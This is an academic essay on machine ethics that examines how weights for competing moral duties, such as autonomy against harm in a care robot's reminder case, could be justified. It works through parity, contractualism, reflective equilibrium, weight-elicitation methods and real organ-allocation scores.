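Parity explains why some choices stay optional after sweetening. Suppose you can save five lives only by beating up an innocent man. If respecting his rights and saving the five are on a par, you may do either, and raising the number to six needn't change that. The burning building is harder to explain this way. Saving the child seems better than standing by, and if there is more reason to do it, the highest-total rule still makes it obligatory. Muñoz describes a solution he credits to Derek Parfit, in which saving the child is morally better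 but only on a par with standing by once your non-moral reasons count as well. Anyone who accepts this must give up the claim that the rescue is better overall.

Dorr and colleagues deny that parity exists. If two things can be ranked for goodness at all, they argue, one is better or they are equally good. Part of their evidence is that ordinary inferences such as "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's is better" sound valid. If the papers were on a par, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. Such inferences sound just as valid for qualities with many dimensions, where parity should be most common. They think their principle best explains this pattern, though they don't claim that every argument that sounds valid is valid.

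They also rely on a principle called Strong Monotonicity, which holds that if one thing is good and another isn't, the first is better. This is a problem for sweetening. Suppose the music career falls just short of being good, and an extra ten dollars makes it good. If the law career is good, it is better than the original music career. If it isn't, the improved music career is better than the law career. Either way, the law career can't be on a par with both. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) replies to the arguments from this principle and defends the possibility that some things are incomparable in value. A defender of parity must reject the principle or deny that "good" has a sharp cut-off, and neither seems absurd when a career can be good in such different ways.

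The evidence from ordinary speech is harder to dismiss, but it bears only indirectly on what people may do. Someone persuaded by Dorr and colleagues has to reject a premise of the argument about the two careers, perhaps by saying that one career was slightly better all along and nobody could tell. That would undermine parity as an explanation of optional actions, but not the idea of two weights, since 500, 100 and 5 are comparable numbers.

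### The promise, the child and the bystander

Frances Kamm's best-known case adds a third option to the burning building. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and you see the child on your way there. You can stand by, save the child and suffer severe burns, or keep your promise. Three judgements about pairs of these actions seem right:

- You may stand by instead of saving the child.
- You may save the child instead of keeping your promise.
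- You may not stand by instead of keeping your promise.

No set of totals fits all three judgements. The first requires standing by to total at least as much as saving the child, and the second requires saving the child to total at least as much as keeping the promise. Standing by must then total at least as much as keeping the promise, which contradicts the third.

Kamm attributes this to different factors favouring the two better actions. You can be required to make greater efforts to keep a promise than to save a life, but saving a life can justify setting more things aside. Muñoz objects that this explanation fails if you could also save a second child at no extra cost. On Kamm's view, saving one child is easier to justify than keeping the promise, so anything that makes it wrong to save only one would also make it wrong to keep the promise. But the chance to save both makes it wrong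 to save only one, without obliging you to suffer the burns instead of going to the café.

Muñoz's own explanation is that the burns excuse you from saving the child but not from going to the café, since going there wouldn't burn you. Some philosophers conclude that reasons are contrastive, meaning that the weight of a reason for an action depends on the alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives your reason to stand by a weight of 500 against saving the child and 0 against keeping the promise. If the promise has a justifying weight and a requiring weight of 25 each, the two-weight rule gives the right verdicts. Standing by is wrong because its justifying weight of 0 is less than the promise's requiring weight of 25. Keeping the promise is permissible because it also spares you the burns, which raises its justifying weight to 525, against a requiring weight of 100 for saving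 the child. Saving the child is also permissible, since its justifying weight of 100 exceeds the combined requiring weight of 30 from the promise and the burns.

This much contrast departs little from the weighted-sum model, where the burns also cancel out whenever both actions avoid them. The model can't represent the pattern of permissions, but parity can, because parity isn't transitive. Saving the child could be on a par with both of the other actions even though one of them is better than the other.

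Dale Dorsey describes a case with a stronger kind of contrast. You could beat up a stranger, Roy, and take his money, then either buy yourself a car or save ten lives. Dorsey thinks that you may buy the car instead of saving the ten, and that you may rob Roy to save the ten, but that you may not rob him to buy the car. The first judgement is doubtful, as Muñoz partly concedes. If it is right, the car counts for a lot against other people's needs but very little against Roy's rights. The loss of the car is the same in both comparisons, so the difference can't come from the scores. Muñoz suggests that people have a prerogative to pursue their own interests except by violating rights. A designer who agreed would need two weights for a person's interests, one against aid and one against rights.

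Muñoz doesn't think the weights also depend on which other options are available. In his cases, an action is permissible from a longer list exactly when it is permissible against each alternative on its own. If this holds generally, a designer can check actions two at a time. Otherwise, any new option could change the weights used to compare the old ones.

### What the repairs leave to justify

In *The Weight of Reasons*, Tucker distinguishes how reasons combine from how much each one matters. He says an account of how they combine is like an equation whose variables have no values yet. Both repairs change the equation, but the designer still has to find the values.

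With two weights per duty, the robot in the reminder case needs six numbers instead of three. Since only the ratios matter, the designer has to defend five ratios instead of two. Ross's seven duties would need thirteen ratios instead of six. Some philosophers add a third value to settle which permissible action is better. Muñoz uses requiring weight for this instead, so saving the child, with a requiring weight of 100, is better than standing by, with 5.

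Verdicts about cases can provide some evidence for the extra numbers. To estimate the justifying weight of avoiding an injury, one can ask how bad the injury must be before it excuses someone from a rescue. To estimate its requiring weight, one can ask how trivial the benefit to others must be before it is wrong to accept the injury. But a model with more adjustable numbers can fit more sets of verdicts, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the weights.

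A designer who accepts parity avoids some false precision but gives up exact totals. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, contrasts parity with a "standard view" on which units can always measure the difference between cardinally ranked items, and one item is always better unless they are equally good. The weighted-sum model and the conjoint-measurement theorem both presuppose that view. With parity, the designer no longer has to explain why autonomy counts for 1.5 instead of 1.4, but must still say where parity ends. Five lives may be on a par with Jerry's right not to be beaten, and a billion lives surely outweigh it, so a criterion has to place a boundary, even a blurred one, somewhere in between.

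Replacing each exact total with a range doesn't fully capture the pattern either. Suppose an action is wrong only if its whole range lies below that of some alternative, and suppose you can stand by, keep your promise, save one child, or save two at the same cost. The range for keeping the promise must then lie wholly above the range for standing by, and the range for saving two wholly above the range for saving one. Muñoz points out that this always produces a further, unwanted verdict. If the range for saving one reaches no higher than the range for standing by, the range for keeping the promise lies above both, so saving one child is wrong even when keeping the promise is the only alternative. If the range for saving one reaches higher, the range for saving two lies above the range for standing by, so the sacrifice becomes obligatory.

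### When one acceptable action is enough

A defender of single weights can reply that a robot needs to find only one permissible action, and a weighted sum can supply one even if it wrongly rules out other permissible actions. On this view, the cases of optional sacrifice count against the sum as a standard of rightness but not as a decision procedure.

The reply works rather well in the hardest cases above. Saving one person instead of two does worse on one duty and no better on any other, and so does standing by instead of going to the café, so a robot with any positive weights will avoid both. Sergio Tenenbaum objects that separate justifying and requiring weights seem to let people switch between options arbitrarily. The sum also avoids this problem, because a robot with fixed weights makes the same choice every time the scores are the same.

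The reply changes what the care robot's designers have to prove. If Notify and Accept are both acceptable, the robots with autonomy weights of 1.2 and 1.5 both behave acceptably, and neither designer has to show that the other is wrong. But the designers still need grounds for thinking both actions are acceptable, and the weighted sum doesn't provide any. When a missed dose could kill the patient, one of the two robots may well be acting wrongly.

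An institution that uses the sum to judge people can't rely on this reply. Suppose a hospital scores a nurse's choice between working a third night in a row and going home to sleep, and the extra shift gets the higher total. The hospital may have good reason to ask her to stay. But if it takes the total to show that she was wrong to refuse, it will discipline her for declining an optional sacrifice.

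## Grounding the weights in moral theory

Anyone who relies on a weighted total, whether to guide a robot or to judge a nurse, has to defend the weights. Moral philosophers have proposed several standards that could justify them. Some could yield a number for each duty, or at least a narrow range. Others yield only a ranking, such as that autonomy matters no more than avoiding harm, though a ranking is sometimes enough to decide a case.

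### Weights that fit considered judgements

Most moral philosophers justify principles by a method Rawls named reflective equilibrium. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person starts with considered judgements, which she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for principles that would account for them. Where the judgements and principles conflict, she revises one or the other, taking account of relevant arguments and theories, until they agree. By this standard, a set of weights is justified if it survives the process.

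Suppose a designer is confident about two cases. In the first, a clear-headed patient refuses a vitamin, and the robot should accept her refusal. Autonomy has the same scores as in the reminder case, and Notify leads by 2 units on beneficence alone. With the other weights at 1, the designer's judgement requires $3w > 2$, so autonomy's weight $w$ must be more than 2/3. In the second, missing a dose would do severe harm and also cost the patient a large separate benefit, and the robot should call the nurse. Notify now leads by 4 units on each of the other two duties, which requires $8 > 3w$, so $w$ must be less than 8/3. The answer in the reminder case depends on whether $w$ is above or below 4/3, and the two judgements don't settle this because they allow weights well above and well below 4/3.

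More judgements of this kind would not help much. People are confident about cases where one side clearly wins, and those cases rule out only extreme weights. Rawls lets people discard judgements they make with hesitation, but those are the ones that could narrow the range. Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence is no reason to dismiss a judgement before the process begins, and for weights he seems to be right. Even someone with a firm view of every possible case would end up with a range, because on the five-point scale some weights, such as 1.26 and 1.33, always give the same verdicts.

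A theory about why autonomy matters could narrow the range further. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, requires such a theory to have independent support. A designer might say that autonomy outweighs a mild harm because patients have authority over their own bodies. If he believes in that authority only because of his verdicts about refusals, the theory adds no support beyond those verdicts. If he also believes in it because of his views about assault or forced labour, it gives him a further reason for a high weight, though hardly a reason for 1.5 in particular.

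The utilitarian Richard Brandt objected that a coherent set of beliefs may still be fiction. Defenders reply that a view that has survived comparison with many rival principles and arguments is usually more credible than one that hasn't. This reply is reasonable but less helpful when two careful people end up with different views.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, simulated how often that happens. Each agent starts with random commitments about seven sentences, linked by randomly generated arguments, and then alternately adjusts a theory and its commitments. Of 13,621 starting points that led to a full equilibrium, 10,440 (77%) led to only one. But among 2,444 pairs of agents who began from different commitments and each reached exactly one equilibrium, only 648 (27%) reached the same one. Agents who began closer together tended to finish closer together,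 and colleagues in a hospital start with far more in common than random agents do. The process also raised the share of pairs with compatible commitments from 7% to 31%. However, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modeled a whole community and found it surprisingly difficult to get the members to converge on a few equilibria, even though every member reached one individually.

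Freivogel's model also contains a weighted sum. It gives a weight of 0.55 to how well the theory fits the commitments, 0.35 to how systematic the theory is, and 0.10 to how close the agent stays to its starting point. Freivogel chose these values by searching for ones that often led to a full equilibrium, and changing the weight of systematicity changed how often the agents' results were compatible. A designer who wanted to compute the weights of duties with such a model would first have to justify these three weights.

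The philosopher T. M. Scanlon accepts that two people can be equally justified in holding conflicting views. This might be true of the designers who chose 1.2 and 1.5. Each could then defend his number to the patient's daughter, but neither could explain why her mother got his robot rather than the other designer's.

### Deriving the weights from welfare

Two utilitarians who disagree about the weight of autonomy at least know what evidence would bear on their dispute. Hare justified everyday moral rules by the happiness they tend to produce, and the same reasoning can justify weights. Let $C$ be a case the robot may meet, $a_{\mathbf{w}}(C)$ the action that the weights $\mathbf{w}$ select in it, and $W$ the welfare that results. The best weights are those that maximise

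$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,W(a_{\mathbf{w}}(C),\,C)\,\big],$$

the average welfare over the cases the robot can expect.

Suppose the robot will meet 100 refusals like the one in the reminder case. If it accepts them all, 20 patients become ill and lose 10 units of happiness each. If it tells the nurse each time, nobody becomes ill, but all 100 patients feel spied on and lose 1.5 units each. The total loss is 200 units from accepting and 150 from notifying, so with the other weights at 1, any weight for autonomy below 4/3 is best. If patients instead lose 2.5 units each from feeling spied on, the total loss from notifying is 250 units, and any weight above 4/3 is best. These cases show only whether the weight should be above or below 4/3, though a more varied set of cases would narrow the range.

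Hospital records can show how many patients become ill, which gives the two designers more evidence than they had before. But someone still has to decide how many units of happiness a person loses by becoming ill, compared with feeling spied on. The trade-off between two duties has become a trade-off between two kinds of unhappiness. That is progress if happiness is a single quantity, because there is then a fact to discover, though hospital records don't contain it.

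In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock give duties only a temporary role in their imagined robot, HedonMed. The duties serve as rules of thumb when HedonMed has too little time or information to work out which actions produce enough happiness. It keeps calculating while it follows a rule, and drops the rule once it has an answer. The rules are those that work in a particular place and time. A weight for autonomy that suits one hospital could therefore be wrong for another, or for the same hospital after it hires more tactful nurses.

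Lucas and Comstock are not clear about how much happiness is enough. They define an adequate decision as one that makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. But they hold that a doctor should leave Paul in mild pain if Peter would die without the medicine, and by the end they give the robot a duty to produce the greatest good. The choice of standard affects the weights. Autonomy weights of 1.2 and 1.5 might both be acceptable if the robot only has to do well enough, but if it has to produce the greatest good, one of them is wrong unless Notify and Accept happen to produce equal amounts of good.

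Hare's theory supports weights only as a decision procedure, so a robot that follows the best available weights still does the wrong thing whenever another action would have had better results. Rule consequentialism could support weights as a standard of rightness. *Deontology*, which defends an approach close to Ross's, quotes Brad Hooker's version of rule consequentialism. In that version, an act is wrong if and only if it violates the code of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone internalised it. An act that follows the code is therefore right even when breaking the code would have done more good.

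But the best code has to be simple enough for people to learn and appealing enough for them to follow, since rules that suit perfectly moral agents might be disastrous for humans. A list of seven duties with decimal weights is easy to program into a robot, but it is hard to imagine parents teaching it to their children. If the standard of rightness is the best code for people, that code may well contain no weights.

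For a follower of Ross, rule consequentialism has the same drawback as HedonMed, since it supports keeping a promise only because a general practice of keeping promises does good.

### The strength of a person's complaint

Scanlon's own theory, contractualism, rests on what people can justify to one another instead of on total happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. Testing whether someone can reasonably reject a principle means comparing individuals' objections to it with individuals' objections to the alternatives. If a principle burdens me but every alternative would burden someone else more, I can't reasonably reject it. The weight of a duty would then be the strength of the complaint a person has when someone violates it.

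In the reminder case, the complaint about being reported and the complaint about becoming ill would come from the same patient. But contractualists evaluate general principles, which affect many patients. A principle of always notifying burdens patients who had good reasons to refuse, while a principle of always accepting refusals burdens patients whose refusal was a mistake.

Suppose 100 patients each have a complaint of strength 1 under the first principle, and one patient has a complaint of strength 20 under the second. If we add the complaints, the robot should accept refusals, because 100 is more than 20. On Scanlon's view we normally compare individual complaints, so the robot should notify, because 20 is more than 1 however many patients have the lesser complaint.

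The comparison would come out the same if the strengths were 2 and 1. Contractualists therefore need only rank complaints, while a weighted sum also requires equal steps between strengths. A designer can't use a ranking as a set of multipliers, however. He could still add up the burdens that fall on a single patient, since Scanlon objects only to adding across people. But he would have to stop using scores like the Andersons', which can combine the severity of an effect with the number of people it affects.

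A complaint can also be strong for reasons other than the size of the burden. A robot that reported only refusals by patients of one race would impose the same burden on each patient it reported as a robot that reported refusals at random. Those patients would have a much stronger complaint, because the policy would fail to respect them as persons. A designer who scores only harm, benefit and autonomy would miss this difference.

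Scanlon's theory also covers only what people owe each other, so it provides no weight for Ross's duty of self-improvement, since nobody else can complain if someone neglects it. A follower of Ross might also resist the theory for a deeper reason. *Deontology* observes that Scanlon makes basic principles pass a common test, whereas Ross denies that there is any such test. The conflict may be less serious than it looks. In *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, McNaughton cites Robert Audi's suggestion that a principle could be self-evident and also follow from a theory, much as a theorem can have two independent proofs. McNaughton agrees with Audi about how we could know the principle, but leaves open whether the duties would still be distinct if they all came from one source.

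Explaining what makes one complaint stronger than another is much harder. A reasonable person withdraws her objection when she sees that someone else's is more pressing, but two reasonable people may disagree about which is more pressing. The designer who chose 1.5 can say that a patient whose refusal is ignored has the stronger complaint, and the designer who chose 1.2 can deny it. Contractualism helps by specifying whose objections to compare, but the designers still need to judge how strong each objection is.

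### The weight of a particular promise or refusal

A follower of Ross could weigh only this patient's refusal, without giving autonomy a general weight. The strength of a duty would then depend on features of the particular case, such as how solemn a promise was or how serious a harm would be. McNaughton argues that this explains much of what Ross says about conflicts. A promise counts separately from the good that breaking it would do, so the good has to be large enough to outweigh that particular promise. The more solemn the promise, the larger the good must be, and this requires no general ranking of promises above benefits.

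This fits ordinary cases well. Suppose two clear-headed patients refuse the same tablet, one because her religion forbids an ingredient and the other because it tastes bitter. Both refusals are fully autonomous, so accepting either one scores +2, but the religious refusal seems to matter more. An autonomy weight of 1.5 might suit the first patient and 1.2 the second.

The formula can accommodate this, because a verdict depends only on the product of each weight and score. The designer can set every weight to 1 and put the whole strength of each refusal into its score. But he then has to know how strong a religious refusal is compared with a day of stomach pain. The features of each case only allow comparisons within the same duty. A solemn promise binds more than a casual one, and a severe harm is worse than a mild one, but this doesn't show how solemn a promise must be to balance a given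 harm. The designer also can no longer rely on a stored weight, and needs a rule for turning the features of each refusal into a strength.

McNaughton considers a stronger reading of Ross, on which we may break a promise only if the good at stake is very great and the promise is trivial compared with other promises. No amount of good would then justify breaking a really solemn promise. He finds this view unattractive for promises but more plausible for serious harms, such as killing an innocent child.

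Fixed weights can imitate this pattern on a short scale. Suppose fidelity has a weight of 1.5 and beneficence a weight of 1, and each duty is scored from −2 to +2. If keeping a solemn promise scores +2 on fidelity and breaking it scores −2, keeping it leads by 6 on fidelity, while breaking it can lead by at most 4 on beneficence. With a trivial promise, scored +1 and −1, keeping it leads by only 3, so the largest benefits can outweigh it. But this works only because the scale stops at 2, where saving a city may score no higher than saving a hospital ward. If the scale had no upper limit, some benefit would be large enough to outweigh the most solemn promise.

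### Equal weights

A designer who finds none of these arguments convincing might give every duty a weight of 1 because he sees no reason to favour any of them. This would fix exact numbers and seems to require no moral theory, but the results depend on how he divides morality into duties.

In the reminder case, equal weights favour Notify by 1 to 0. Suppose a colleague points out that the table combines two of the robot's duties under autonomy: to respect the patient's control over her treatment, and to respect her wish that the nurse not hear about it. Each duty has the scores that autonomy had.

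| Duty | Notify | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | +1 | −1 |
| Beneficence | +1 | −1 |
| Control over treatment | −1 | +2 |
| Confidentiality | −1 | +2 |
| Total | 0 | 2 |

Accept now wins by 2 to 0. Every duty still has a weight of 1, and nothing about the patient has changed. Splitting autonomy has the same effect as doubling its weight, which puts it above the turning point of 4/3.

Ross's own list raises the same difficulty. He regroups self-improvement and justice under beneficence, which reduces the seven duties to five. If all duties have equal weight, the three duties to produce good have 3/7 of the total weight (about 43%) before the regrouping and 1/5 (20%) after it. Ross was simplifying his classification, and presumably didn't mean to make doing good less important.

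A defender of equal weights can object that the colleague has counted one duty twice. The objection is right if control and confidentiality matter only because autonomy does. But if confidentiality matters separately, splitting the duty corrects an omission. The designer needs a theory of which duties are basic to tell which is true, so he can't claim to be neutral.

Even the correct list of duties would not show that they are equally weighty. Having no reason to think autonomy matters more than beneficence is different from having a reason to think they matter equally. Equal weights also mean little until the scores for each duty are on a common scale.

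### Ranges of admissible weights

A designer who can't defend a single weight for a duty may be able to defend a range. He can call a set of weights admissible if he has no good reason to exclude it, and have the robot act on a weighted total only when every admissible set selects the same action. Cullity mentions the related idea of giving each reason a range of values, as a possible response to reasons that have no unique value.

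In the reminder case, with the other weights at 1, Notify's lead over Accept is

$$V(\text{Notify}) - V(\text{Accept}) = 4 - 3w.$$

If the admissible weights $w$ for autonomy run from 1 to 1.3, Notify always wins, by 1 to 0 at the lower end and by 0.7 to 0.6 at the upper end. Checking the two ends is enough because the lead shrinks steadily as $w$ grows. If the range runs from 1 to 2, there is no verdict, because Notify wins by 1 to 0 at the lower end and Accept wins by 2 to 0 at the upper end.

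Uncertainty about the other duties can also change the verdict. If the weight of autonomy stays between 1 and 1.3 but the weight of beneficence can fall as low as 0.8, Notify no longer wins across the whole range. With beneficence at 0.8 and autonomy at 1.3, Accept wins by 0.8 to 0.5.

Sometimes an order of weights is enough. If autonomy weighs no more than either of the other two duties, then

$$2\,(w_{\text{nonmal}} + w_{\text{ben}}) \ge 4\,w_{\text{aut}} > 3\,w_{\text{aut}},$$

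and Notify wins whatever the exact numbers are. An order that puts autonomy first doesn't settle the case. Both designers put it first, since 1.2 and 1.5 are each more than 1, and their robots still act differently.

Ranges can also represent comparisons that seem to have no exact answer. In Cullity's example, someone has more reason to eat at Angela's restaurant than at Bernie's, but their reason to go to a Chopin concert is neither stronger nor weaker than their reason to eat at either restaurant. Suppose a meal at Angela's provides 5 units of dining, a meal at Bernie's provides 4, and the concert provides 7 units of music. Suppose also that a unit of dining is worth anywhere from 1 to 2 units of music. At every rate in that range, a meal at Angela's is worth more than a meal at Bernie's. But the meal at Angela's is worth between 5 and 10 units of music and the meal at Bernie's between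 4 and 8, so each is worth more than the concert at some rates and less at others.

The ends of a range also need justification, since moving the upper end from 1.3 to 1.4 would leave the robot without a verdict in the reminder case. The designer can look for the ends by starting with every positive weight and excluding those that conflict with something he can defend. His confident judgements about the vitamin and the severe harm exclude weights below 2/3 and above 8/3, but the remaining weights don't settle the reminder case. A utilitarian may be able to exclude more. If feeling spied on harms each of the 100 patients by between 1.2 and 1.8 units, notifying does at most 180 units of harm and accepting does 200, so only weights below 4/3 remain.

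Making a range too wide is safer than making it too narrow. The extra weights may leave the robot without a verdict where it should have one, but they can never reverse a verdict. A range that is too narrow may leave out the correct weight, and the robot may then act wrongly even though every weight it checked gave the same verdict. A weight should therefore stay in the range until someone gives a reason to remove it.

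A range from 1 to 2 might mean that autonomy has an exact weight the designer doesn't know, or that it has no exact weight. Cullity thinks some comparisons would have no exact answer even for someone with all the relevant information. If the weight is unknown, the designer should admit to the patient's daughter that the robot may have done the wrong thing. If there is no exact weight, he may be able to tell her that either action was acceptable.

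In either case, the robot has to do something when different admissible weights lead to different actions. Designers would naturally have it ask a person. In the reminder case that person is the nurse, and asking her means choosing Notify, the action the patient objects to. Waiting means choosing Accept. So the designer has to pick a default, and he can't justify it by the weights, since they don't determine which action to take.

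## Taking the weights from people's judgements

If the range of admissible weights is too wide to settle the reminder case, a designer could try to narrow it by asking the patients, nurses and relatives affected by what the robot does. Decision analysts have several methods for turning people's views into numbers.

### Ratings and pairwise comparisons

The simplest method is direct rating. Each member of a panel divides 100 points among the three duties, and the designer uses the averages as weights. This is quick, but few people have anything definite in mind when they give autonomy 40 points instead of 45. They also don't have to consider how much each score can vary, as they would in swing weighting.

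The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book, breaks the task into comparisons between two items at a time. People say how many times as important one item is as the other, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. Suppose a nurse says that autonomy is as important as non-maleficence, that non-maleficence is as important as beneficence, and that autonomy is twice as important as beneficence. Each entry in the first three columns below gives the importance of the row's duty relative to the column's duty.

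| | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Cube root of product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.327 |
| Beneficence | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.794 | 0.260 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.260 | 0.413 |

To get the weights, the designer multiplies the three entries in each row, takes the cube root of each product, and divides each cube root by the sum of the three. Saaty's own procedure uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three items. With these weights, Accept scores higher in the reminder case, 0.24 to 0.17.

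The nurse's answers are slightly inconsistent, since her first two imply that autonomy and beneficence are equally important and her third implies that they aren't. If she withdrew her third answer, all the weights would be equal and Notify would win. If she withdrew the second, the weights would be in the ratio 2 : 1 : 2 and the actions would tie. If she withdrew the first, the ratio would be 1 : 1 : 2 and Accept would win. Saaty's method produces a compromise between the three answers, so she never has to decide which one to give up. It includes a test for inconsistency, but her answers pass, with a consistency ratio of about 0.05 against the usual limit of 0.1.

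### Weights fitted to verdicts

People are more used to judging cases than to comparing duties in the abstract, so a designer might collect verdicts and look for weights that reproduce them. Suppose the panel chooses Notify in the reminder case. This shows only that

$$2\,(w_{\text{nonmal}} + w_{\text{ben}}) > 3\,w_{\text{aut}}.$$

If the three weights sum to 1, autonomy must have less than 40% of the total. Each way of dividing the total corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the panel's verdict rules out 36% of the triangle's area. The remaining area contains infinitely many sets of weights, some of them very different. For example, the weights (5, 0.1, 3) and (0.1, 5, 3), given in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy, both favour Notify by 2.1 to 0.9. But if the next patient's medicine would prevent a harm without providing any separate benefit, the first set still favours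 Notify, by 2 to 1, while the second favours Accept, by 5.9 to −2.9.

Further verdicts would rule out more of the triangle, but some region usually remains however many the panel gives. A program that reports a single set of weights has to pick one from that region, perhaps the first that fits or the one nearest the middle. This choice, which no panel member made, can decide the next patient's case.

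The Andersons' programs MedEthEx and GenEth learn rules from cases that people have judged. The program that Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit describe in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* learns weights instead. It represents a moral problem as a graph that links each option to the reasons for and against it. Other items in the graph can amplify, weaken or cancel a reason. The program can therefore represent conditions and modifiers that a plain list of duties lacks, but it still adds up the adjusted reasons.

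In their example, your mother has made you promise to eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece is watching you. The promise has a weight of 2, your pleasure 2, her hunger 3 and her pleasure 2. She also stole a toy today, which counts 3 against rewarding her with cake. Eating the cake yourself totals 4 and giving it to her totals 3 + 2 − 3 = 2. Then your mother releases you from the promise, which reduces its weight to 0. You also learn that your niece regrets the theft, which reduces the theft's weight from 3 to 1 on the simplest of their formulas. Eating the cake now totals 2 and giving it away totals 4.

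Alcaraz and colleagues made these numbers up for illustration. They use a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, to find weights from judged cases. It starts with ten sets of weights, each weight between 0 and 5, and counts how many judged cases each set gets right. It keeps most of the better sets, combines parts of others, changes some weights at random, and repeats this for 100 generations.

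To test the program, they generated a large graph with hidden weights, drew 500 random cases from it, and used the hidden weights to compute which of five options were permissible in each. The program learned from 200 cases and then predicted the verdicts in the other 300. It got roughly 90% right when the graph had 50 considerations and more than 80% when it had 100. In a second experiment, they compared four formulas for how modifiers change a reason's weight. They trained the program with each formula on cases generated by each of the four, and average accuracy was between 90.3% and 95.7% in all sixteen combinations.

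Alcaraz and colleagues regard this as good news, and it is for anyone who only wants to predict verdicts. It also means that a program that models modifiers incorrectly can predict verdicts about as well as one that models them correctly, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the learned weights match the hidden ones. These tests had hidden weights because the experimenters put them there, but the verdicts of a panel of nurses may not come from any single set of weights. The designer also has to supply the graph's structure, which means deciding beforehand what counts as a reason and what only modifies one.

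### Public choices about kidneys

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, estimated weights from people's choices. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, and often several sets tie. The researchers wanted weights for choosing between the tied sets, because the committees that run exchanges often set weights ad hoc.

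The researchers first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk, an online platform, to name features of patients that an allocation policy morally ought to consider, and features it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. Health-related behaviour came up 53 and 5 times, and general health 44 and 9 times. The researchers then gave each of these three features two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people saw all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients and chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney.

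To turn these 8,092 choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. Each profile $i$ has a score $p_i$, and the probability that a participant picks $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

The 30-year-old light drinker with no other illness scored 1. The score fell to 0.236 if that patient had skin cancer in remission, and to 0.103 if the patient instead drank heavily. A 70-year-old light drinker with no other illness scored 0.070, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission scored lowest, at 0.003.

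The scores measure how reliably people choose one patient over another, not how much more they think that patient's transplant matters. They imply that about 81% of people would choose the healthy 30-year-old over the one with cancer in remission, since 1/(1 + 0.236) is 0.81. They don't imply that treating the healthy patient is four times as important, and Freedman and colleagues deny that it is. If every participant had thought the healthy patient slightly more deserving, the gap between the scores would have been far larger, even though nobody would have thought the difference was great.

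For this reason they used the weights only to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. The participants had never compared different numbers of patients. If the weights had been used for such comparisons, one kidney for the top profile would have outweighed seven kidneys, one for each of the other profiles, because the seven lower scores sum to less than 0.5.

The researchers also fitted a model with one weight for each attribute. The published table appears to list this model's scores beside the wrong profiles, since the score shown for the healthy 70-year-old is the one the model implies for a 30-year-old with the two drawbacks other than age. When matched to the right profiles, the scores are close to those estimated directly and rank the eight profiles in the same order. These participants' choices therefore fit a simple sum of attribute weights quite well, at least on a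 logarithmic scale.

In simulations of five years of daily matching, the ordinary algorithm and the weighted one both found kidneys for about 61.7% of pairs. The weighted one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one, while the ordinary one treated all profiles alike. Nearly all the difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the estimated scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the same order, the results hardly changed.

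The two sets of weights can disagree. If the choice is between treating the best and worst profiles and treating the second and third, the first pair has the higher total under the original scores, 1.003 to 0.339, but the second pair does under the evenly spaced ones, 1.997 to 1.993. Such choices evidently mattered little in the simulated pool, so where weights only break ties, a designer may need to defend little more than a ranking. The reminder case requires more, because a ranking that puts autonomy first doesn't settle it.

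### A weighted sum for donated lungs

In March 2023 the United States began using a weighted sum to decide who is offered a donated lung. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the country's allocation rules, had previously sorted candidates into 36 classes by age, blood type and distance from the donor, and offered lungs to one class after another. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) explains that a patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could rank below a patient 249 nautical miles away whose blood type matched exactly, even if the more distant patient was much closer to death.

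Under the new system, each candidate gets a rating from 0 to 100 on each attribute. The network multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results to get a composite score out of 100. Urgency has a weight of 25%, so a patient rated 75.608 for urgency gets 18.902 points. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives revised weights, which have applied since May 2026.

| Attribute | Weight from 2023 (%) | Weight from May 2026 (%) |
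|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Blood type that is hard to match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height that is hard to match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor) | 10 | 15 |

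The committee that designed the score took some care over whether each day should count equally. It rated survival after a transplant on a straight line, so every extra day counts the same. For urgency it used a curve that gets steeper as death approaches, because a patient with four days left who loses one has lost a quarter of her time to find a lung, while a patient with 100 days left has lost only 1%.

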